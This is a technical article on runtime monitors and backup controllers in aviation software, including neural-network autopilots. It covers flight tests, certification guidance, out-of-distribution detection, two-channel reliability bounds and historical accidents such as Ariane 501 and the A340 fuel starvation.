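The software then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

Suppose that the pilot pushes forward and commands 0.5 g, the backup commands 2 g, and β is 0.01 per metre.

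| Smallest predicted margin | Backup's share, λ | Command sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 5% | 0.6 g |
| 100 m | 37% | 1.1 g |
| 50 m | 61% | 1.4 g |
| 0 m | 100% | 2.0 g |

Most systems that use barrier functions instead solve an optimisation problem many times a second to find the safe command closest to the pilot's. Blending takes less computation, but it changes the pilot's command slightly even when that command is already safe.

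Singletary and colleagues told the pilots to try to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft stayed within the required range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet (about 5,700 to 6,900 metres) while the pilot kept partial control. In another, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, an invisible boundary on the map. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary, then counteracted about 25 seconds of aggressive attempts to roll towards it. Later tests combined the geofence with an altitude floor and a limit of 4 g.

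Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, with some imperfections. The measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. This happened because the software limited only the commanded load, and the real aircraft responded less smoothly than the model. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The guardrails also became active fairly far from the floor. A stronger response near the floor would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

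Fourteen successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per test at 99% confidence, so most of the case for Guardrails depends on its mathematical proof. The proof applies to a simplified aircraft, a point mass in still air with an angle of attack of zero. The software does not control airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails could therefore keep an aircraft above its floor while letting it slow towards a stall. The researchers suggest limits on angle of attack and pitch to help prevent this. Singletary also runs a company that develops such safety software commercially, which is a reason to want tests by other teams.

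### Why neural networks attract this approach

Engineers want to use neural networks for tasks such as finding a runway in a camera image, because nobody can write precise rules for what a runway looks like in all weather. A network multiplies its inputs by thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples.

The usual evidence from test coverage and traceability reveals little about a neural network that processes images. The same few lines of code process every image, so a handful of tests can run all of that code, and even full MC/DC would not show whether the weights are right. An engineer can trace the line "if airspeed < 100" to a requirement, but cannot trace a weight's value of −0.037 to one. Training the network again might produce completely different weights that work equally well. The FAA's *Roadmap for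 Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, concludes that the links between requirements and implementation "are broken" for a learned system.

A monitor can avoid this difficulty by checking the aircraft's behaviour instead of the network's internal calculations. The 175-metre calculation is the same whether a neural network, a conventional autopilot or a person put the aircraft into the dive. But the monitor needs its own information about what is safe. If a network reports that the runway is ten metres to the left when it is straight ahead, a monitor with only the same camera image may be unable to detect the mistake. It would need a second source, such as a GPS position or a radio landing signal, and engineers then have to consider whether that source is good enough to land with by itself.

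### What the guidance allows

NASA's handbook topic *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends against using AI in safety-critical roles without an approved safety case, because "no provable means yet exists" to certify machine learning for those roles. A project that does use AI there has to explain why, and whether the AI will act with or without other checks.

The topic calls for runtime safety monitoring and "circuit breakers" that respond to violations. Its examples of what to monitor, such as the rate of flagged content and how often a model refuses to answer, suit a chatbot better than an autopilot. On testing, NASA says traditional code coverage doesn't apply to neural networks and that projects need to show that each part of a network affects the output. But it also says AI must satisfy all of the directive's requirements, which include full coverage of safety-critical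 code. A project with a safety-critical network would probably have to resolve this tension with its technical authority.

The FAA distinguishes between "learned" systems, which stop changing before they enter service, and "learning" systems, which keep adapting in flight. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, but with new methods of showing compliance. It regards learning systems as a subject for research. In 2024 it estimated that methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. Until then, companies agree on criteria with the agency for each project, preferably starting with less critical uses.

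The roadmap also treats runtime assurance as a research topic and asks three questions about it:

- Did the designers get the monitor's model right?
- If the backup can guarantee safety, why isn't it the main system?
- How confident can anyone be in the backup's guarantee?

The second question often has a reasonable answer. A pull-up keeps an F-16 off the ground but doesn't take it to its destination, and a backup that only flies level can't complete a landing. The other two are harder because both depend on assumptions like the 40 m/s² in the dive calculation. If the aircraft can manage only 30 m/s² with a heavy load, it needs 217 metres, and a monitor set for 175 metres would act too late. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024 that included runtime assurance, still calls for new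 standards and certification processes.

EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of its latest guidance for comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation in which a person may not be present. In a paper prepared for a September conference, EASA (2026) asks how operators will detect declining performance and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

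The industry standard is narrower. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing ARP6983/ED-324 for aircraft and air traffic systems that use machine learning. According to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than assurance level C, two levels below the most critical. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped at the time to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. It also lists a report on reinforcement learning planned for mid-2027.

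The first issue would therefore not cover a network that directly controls an airliner's elevators, even after publication. This makes runtime assurance attractive to manufacturers, who could try to argue that a conventional monitor and backup prevent the catastrophic outcome. None of these documents settles when a regulator should accept that argument.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks can fail badly on inputs unlike their training examples, so engineers may want to switch to the backup before the network makes a visible mistake. One way is to define the conditions in which the network may operate. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list altitude, lighting, weather and a geofence as possible limits. A conventional monitor can check most of these with ordinary sensors. But an image can be unfamiliar to the network even in permitted conditions, for example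 if the airport has repainted its runway.

Other monitors use the network's own response to measure how unusual an input is. In 2018, Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant published one such method, ODIN, and tested it on a network trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. They compared it with a simple earlier method, setting both to accept 95% of familiar images. The earlier method also accepted 34.7% of images from a different collection, while ODIN accepted 4.3%.

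That is a large improvement, but the false alarms would be a serious problem in flight. If the monitor rejects 5% of familiar images and the camera takes ten images a second, the monitor gives a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring five rejections in a row would reduce this to about one every four days if the errors were independent, but they wouldn't be, because successive images are nearly identical and whatever makes one look unusual is likely to affect the next.

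Detection is harder when familiar and unfamiliar images look alike. Stanislav Fort and colleagues studied two such collections in 2021. Given one image from each, the best earlier detector ranked the unfamiliar one as more unusual about 85% of the time, and a larger network with more training raised this to over 96%. These results are for photographs of everyday objects, so they don't provide an error rate for a runway in fog.

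The choice of test data can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA talk by Brat, gives an example using video. If engineers put alternate frames into the training and test sets, each test image has an almost identical neighbour in training, and the measured accuracy is too high. NASA's researchers separated the two sets in time. They also built test sets that differed progressively more from the training data, to find out how far conditions could change before performance dropped. A project could use that result to set the monitor's threshold.

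Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not detect every error, because the network may be wrong about an ordinary image. It may also be right about an unfamiliar one.

### How the arrangement can fail

The complex controller, the monitor and the backup may all depend on the same faulty sensor. If the altimeter in the dive example reads 60 metres too high, the system takes over at a true height of 115 metres instead of 175, and the aircraft hits the ground while still sinking at 69 m/s. A false reading can also make the system intervene when nothing is wrong, as it did on the Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao, where two frozen sensors led the flight computers to push the nose down. Separate sensors reduce this risk if the same ice or software error can't affect more than one of them.

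In some states, the backup has no safe manoeuvre. A fighter in a box canyon may be unable to climb over the walls or turn around, so the monitor has to act before it enters. Low airspeed can have the same effect. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so a fighter that stalls at 60 m/s in level flight can pull at most

$$\left(\frac{100}{60}\right)^2 \approx 2.8\ g$$

at 100 m/s. That leaves an upward acceleration of about 17 m/s², not 40. At a sink rate of 50 m/s, the aircraft needs 97 metres to recover, while a monitor that assumed a full 5 g pull would wait until 56.

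Two backups can also conflict. On the imaginary research aircraft, low-speed protection might lower the nose to regain airspeed, which loses about 50 metres of height in the earlier example. Near the ground, a collision monitor would raise the nose at the same moment. Neither manoeuvre is safe for both hazards. Engineers have to analyse the combination and may find that the only solution is to keep the aircraft out of such states. They also have to relax the collision monitor for landing, when every normal flight comes close to the ground, so protection is weakest then.

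Switching back creates another problem. If a faulty autopilot regains control as soon as the aircraft is five metres above the threshold, it will dive again, and the backup will pull up again. With one cycle every ten seconds, the people aboard would experience 60 hard pull-ups in ten minutes. Repeated interventions can be dangerous, as when MCAS, which was not a backup controller, pushed Lion Air flight 610's nose down more than 20 times.

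Designers can prevent rapid cycling by setting different thresholds for taking and returning control. The backup might take over at 202 metres and return control only above 400 metres after ten seconds of level flight. If the autopilot is faulty, it may be better for the backup to keep control until a pilot or an engineer has found out what went wrong, but a pilot who has just regained consciousness needs control back.

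The autopilot also needs to be ready to resume control. Many controllers add up past errors to correct persistent ones, such as flying slightly too low. If the autopilot keeps adding while the backup is flying, an error of 50 metres for 20 seconds becomes a total of 1,000 metre-seconds, and its first command on regaining control may be violent. Programmers normally reset that total or make it follow the backup's commands. Testers have to test the return of control as well as the takeover, starting from many different states, because the return can be dangerous even after a smooth recovery.

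## How much a monitor should count in certification and investigation

Engineers would like to use monitors as evidence as well as protection. Before an aircraft flies, a developer might ask the regulator to accept less testing of an autopilot because a monitor guards it. After an accident, investigators might use the monitor's records to find out when the autopilot went wrong. Both uses depend on how likely the monitor is to be right and how much the property it checks matters to safety.

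### Proposals for giving monitors credit

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, suggested moving part of certification into the flight itself. Rushby, a computer scientist at the American research institute SRI International, starts from an assurance case, which is a safety case extended to other properties such as security. Its core is a claim of the form

$$A_1, \ldots, A_n,\; S \vdash R,$$

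meaning that the design *S* provably meets the requirement *R* as long as the assumptions *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>n</sub> are true. For the imaginary autopilot, *R* might be the recovery of airspeed within ten seconds, and one assumption might be that the engines respond within five. Engineers check the proof before the flight, and monitors check the assumptions during it.

If the engines take seven seconds to respond, the proof no longer applies, but the aircraft may still be safe because the autopilot may not need extra thrust then. Rushby therefore allows for only logging some broken assumptions and reserving recovery for clearer signs of trouble.

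Some assumptions are too hard to monitor. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 pitched and climbed wildly near Perth, Australia, after its air data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart program relied on the assumption that at most one would be faulty, which is hard to check because software can't always detect which accelerometers are faulty. For such cases, Rushby suggests recording how a program behaves in testing and raising an alert when it does something new in flight. The alert may only mean that the testers missed a harmless situation, so here too logging may be the best response.

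Another proposal is to require less evidence for a component that a monitor guards. In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study funded by NASA and the FAA, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) tried this on paper for an electric air taxi. They assigned a low assurance level to the complicated automatic landing software and a high one to the monitor and a simpler control mode for the pilot. They concluded that the arrangement could be equally safe and had advantages for certification. But the simpler mode needs a highly trained pilot, and they expect air taxi companies to move to pilots with minimal training, in which case the fallback would need new evidence.

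A safety case can also change after the aircraft enters service. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking claims in the case to monitors. If a monitor detects a broken assumption, or if confidence in a claim falls below a set level such as 95%, the software reopens the claim. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew the evidence where necessary. So far the researchers have built only the part that works before deployment, and their example is a hypothetical robot that inspects a nuclear store.

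If a flight records a single gust stronger than the safety case allows, that immediately refutes an assumption, but thousands of uneventful hours add only a little confidence that the failure rate is very low. Somebody also has to decide whether the fleet keeps flying while a claim in the case is unresolved.

### What the rules allow

Under the design, coding and testing requirements in NPR 7150.2D, a project does not have to derive monitors from its own requirements. SWE-134 lists what the software must detect and do but leaves the method open, so a generated monitor is one permitted way to provide some of its protections. The closest guidance in NASA's *SWE-134* is to use at least two runtime assertions per function. An assertion is a check that a programmer writes inside a function, for instance that the thrust command is never negative. It covers one step of a calculation, whereas the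 airspeed requirement describes what the autopilot must achieve in flight.

A monitor doesn't exempt the software it monitors from any requirements. A NASA project still has to test every hazard-related requirement and reach full MC/DC on safety-critical code, unless the authorities grant relief. If engineers can load new properties into a monitor during a mission, as they can with R2U2, the project may also need acceptance tests under SWE-193, which covers uploaded data and rules that affect the system's behaviour. NASA does already use monitors as evidence. Scott and colleagues say that Copilot monitors in safety-critical applications form part of a mission's safety case.

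Civil guidance has gone further. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite an edition of ARP4754 that let a Level A system combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor. SAE International has since revised the document, so a manufacturer would have to check whether the current edition still allows that pairing. Littlewood and Rushby also cite a position paper in which certification experts from Europe and the Americas doubted that development assurance alone was enough for the most critical software and recommended fault tolerance as well.

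ASTM's F3269 standard lists as a benefit of runtime assurance that designers can use functions for which they may be unable to obtain the usual DO-178 evidence. That is an industry committee's view, and the FAA's 2024 roadmap still treated runtime assurance as a research topic. Developers who want credit for a monitor should therefore expect to negotiate for it.

### Multiplying two small probabilities

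Littlewood and Rushby's calculation provides a starting number for such a negotiation. It grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, or occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it may contain no design faults.

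Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the main channel fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let *p*<sub>B</sub> be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. Every demand then falls into one of four cases.

| Main channel on this demand | Simple channel | Does the system fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Perfect | No |
| Works | Imperfect | No |
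| Fails | Perfect | No |
| Fails | Imperfect | Assume that it always does |

The assumption in the last row is deliberately harsh, because an imperfect channel would probably still catch many failures. It gives

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = P(\text{A fails} \mid \text{B is imperfect}) \times p_B = p_A \times p_B.$$

The last step works because imperfection is a permanent property of the simple channel. If an engineer already knows that the main channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000, learning that the other channel has a fault somewhere doesn't change the chance that the main one fails this time. With a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple channel is imperfect, the bound is

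$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7},$$

or 1 in 10 million. To see this by counting, imagine 1,000 projects that each build a monitor by the same method, and suppose that one monitor is imperfect. Each project meets 10,000 demands, and its main channel fails once. That makes 1,000 failures in 10 million demands, and the monitors catch at least 999 of them.

Engineers can't multiply like this for two channels that both certainly contain faults, because hard demands tend to defeat both, as they do with separately written programs. The probability that both fail is then

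$$p_A \times p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where *p*<sub>B</sub> is now the second channel's own failure probability, and θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are each channel's chance of failing on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far the two channels find the same demands hard, and engineers rarely know its value. Littlewood and Rushby avoid it by assuming that an imperfect monitor misses every failure, which no pattern of hard demands can make worse.

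The 1 in 10 million figure is an average over engineers' uncertainty about the monitor. Suppose a fleet meets a million demands, every aircraft carries the same monitor, and the main channels fail about 100 times. There is a 99.9% chance that the monitor catches all of these failures and a 0.1% chance that, in the worst case, it catches none. The average is a tenth of an uncaught failure, but the fleet would have either none or, in the worst case, about 100.

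### The conditions behind the number

Testing can establish the figure of 1 in 10,000 for the main channel. Doing so with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 random demands without a failure, as long as the demands match those in service and the testers can judge every result correctly.

The 1 in 1,000 figure for the monitor is much harder to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple, formally verified channel, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. An expert could apply the rule (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to a developer's record, but the figure would then require 998 earlier monitors, all of them perfect. A single fault found during final testing also disproves the claim, and the developer then has to replace the channel.

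"Perfect" also means free of critical failures in service, so a proof that the monitor's code matches its formula isn't enough to show that the monitor is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the method to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

Assessors also have to allow for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the system needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for these:

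$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1 - C) \times p_A \times p_B.$$

One suggested value for *C* is 1 in 100,000, partly because British nuclear guidance uses that limit for common causes. With that value, the bound worsens from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 100,000, and making the monitor a hundred times better would hardly change it.

*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, works instead from the assessors' confidence in each number. As Littlewood and Rushby summarise it, assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident in the 1 in 10,000 figure and 90% confident in the 1 in 1,000 figure, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 10 million demands. But the remaining 15% doubt means the failure rate could be much higher.

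### A monitor that acts wrongly

A reactor can stop and stay safe, but an aircraft has to keep flying. For aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby consider a monitor that raises an alarm so that another system or the pilots take over. They count failures per hour instead of per demand, and they add the harm from alarms when nothing is wrong:

$$\text{risk per hour} \le c_1\,(M_1 + F_A P_1) + c_2\,(M_2 + F_2 P_2).$$

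| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> | The cost of a missed failure and of a wrong alarm |
| *F*<sub>A</sub> | How often the main channel fails |
| *P*<sub>1</sub> | The probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure |
| *P*<sub>2</sub> | The probability that it has a fault that could make it raise a wrong alarm |
| *F*<sub>2</sub> | How often it raises wrong alarms if it has such a fault |
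| *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub> | The rates of missed failures and wrong alarms due to shared parts, such as sensors |

Suppose the shared parts never fail, the main channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are both 1 in 1,000. The system then misses a failure at most once in 10 million hours. If a faulty monitor raises a wrong alarm once in 1,000 hours, the system raises one at most once in a million hours, which is ten times the maximum rate of missed failures.

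That rate is easily acceptable when an alarm only prompts the crew to check the fuel. If a wrong intervention can crash the aircraft, the same rate is a thousand times the civil target of one in a billion, and *P*<sub>2</sub> would have to fall to one in a million to compensate. A monitor with authority to act therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that only warns.

### Objections to relying on monitors

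A monitor generated from a wrong requirement enforces the mistake. To avoid this, Rushby proposes taking properties from the system's safety case instead of the detailed software requirements, because well-tested software usually meets those requirements even when the aircraft is in trouble. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge gave correct commands to the pumps but couldn't put them on the data bus. Checking that computer against its requirements would have found nothing, but checking how the fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised an alarm early in the flight.

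That helps only if the safety case is right. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the term *C* isn't needed for aircraft monitors, because a simple check derived from the safety case differs so much from the main software. But *C* probably doesn't vanish entirely. If a safety case wrongly assumes that pilots respond within four seconds, the main software and the monitor can both depend on that mistake.

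The A340 also shows how extra equipment can interfere with a warning. A separate unit measured the fuel and could detect a low level, but the warning computer used its signal only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms. Investigators recommended a simpler connection, which would have produced the warning. The objection to complexity therefore applies most strongly to the logic around a monitor, which a proof of the monitor's own code doesn't cover.

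Shared sensors affect the formula through *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub>. Good design can make both terms small, but separate sensors add expense and weight. An engineer who leaves these terms out will greatly overestimate the aircraft's safety.

A monitor that works as specified can still raise false alarms. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their displays went blank. A monitor had treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data bus, so it reset the bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. Proving the monitor's code correct would not have helped, because the roll rate was a poor indicator of a bus fault. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers should measure how reliably the monitored property indicates danger, separately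 from the chance that the monitor is perfect. They doubt that this aircraft should have had such a monitor.

Developers could also use monitors as an excuse for weaker verification. If a developer let the main channel's failure probability rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the bound would rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, and the monitor would have to intervene a hundred times as often. Peterson and colleagues could reply that their method concentrates effort on the monitor and the fallback, where it does the most good. That is reasonable when the fallback can handle frequent use. Rushby and Littlewood's position is more cautious, since Rushby says that runtime methods shouldn't replace assurance before deployment.

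### What monitor records would tell investigators

In the earlier example of an imaginary aircraft, the airspeed probe ices over, the reading drops from 110 m/s to zero, and the thrust command overflows. Ten seconds later, the airspeed monitor reports a violation. If only the verdict survives, investigators will know that the recorded airspeed stayed low for ten seconds, and they may wrongly conclude that the aircraft was already slow when the trouble began.

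Investigators could correct that mistake using the monitor's recorded inputs. No aircraft can slow from 110 m/s to zero between two readings, so the probe must have been wrong. They could also run the inputs through other monitors, such as one for the stricter reading of the requirement. At 16 bytes per reading and ten readings a second, the records for a ten-hour flight take up less than 6 megabytes.

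But the airspeed monitor reads only the airspeed and whether the aircraft is flying. The negative thrust command, which would reveal the overflow, is in the log only if engineers chose to record it. Rushby warns that the component whose monitor raises the alarm may not be the source of the fault. To find the source, investigators can replace parts of a computer model with faulty versions until the model behaves like the real system, then prefer the explanation with the fewest faults. They should treat the result as a lead, since the simplest explanation can be wrong; the 777 near Perth, for example, had two faulty accelerometers.

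An empty log is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The monitor may have been off, missed an event between two readings or been checking something else. The monitor should therefore record a result at every step, with the property's version and limits, in memory that survives a crash. Records from uneventful flights are also useful because they reveal situations that the testers missed. A NASA project could log each violation as a non-conformance, which SWE-052 would require the project to link to the relevant requirement.

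For security, SWE-210 in NPR 7150.2D requires projects to specify how the software will collect, report and store data for detecting attacks. NASA suggests monitoring signs such as failed logins and changes in performance. The same records could help investigators distinguish an attack from a design fault.

### Would a monitor have helped?

The table below applies these ideas to five events. The entries are judgements made in hindsight, not findings by the investigators.

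| Event | Property to monitor | Could anyone have written it beforehand? | Was there a safe response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | The horizontal-velocity value fits in 16 bits | Yes. The developers knew that the conversion could fail | Yes. Stop the alignment routine and keep sending attitude data |
| Mars Polar Lander | No touchdown signal is stored when the lander reaches 40 metres | Yes. The system requirements prohibited earlier use of touchdown data | Yes. Clear the signal and read the sensors again |
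| Qantas 72 | The angle of attack in use stays close to the middle of the three readings | Yes. The computers already used the middle value to detect spikes | Yes. Use the middle value |
| MCAS | The stabiliser never moves so far that the pilots can't hold the nose up | Yes. Boeing required MCAS not to interfere with recovery from a dive | Probably. Switch MCAS off early and accept lighter control forces |
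| A320 upset, 2025 | The elevator command matches one calculated separately | Probably in general terms, but the exact fault is not public | Uncertain. Another computer could take over, but the upset probably happened during a changeover |

The third column shows whether someone could have written the property, which is an easier question than whether anyone would have. Ariane's developers thought the conversion was safe and wanted to save processor time, and a monitor on the same processor would have used some of that time. Boeing's engineers considered a falsely high sensor reading and still saw no need for a redesign.

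What a monitor checks also depends on the document it is generated from. Monitors generated from Mars Polar Lander's software specification would have missed the prohibition, because that document omitted it. A monitor for MCAS's basic rule would have confirmed that the software moved the stabiliser whenever the sensor read high.

Nobody knows how often the properties in the table would have raised false alarms on ordinary flights. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* (Neogi, Young and Dill, 2022) says more generally that it is difficult to assess how well measures such as runtime monitoring succeed. In a fairer test, engineers would write the properties using only the documents that existed before each accident, and the resulting monitors would run on data from the accident and from thousands of normal flights.
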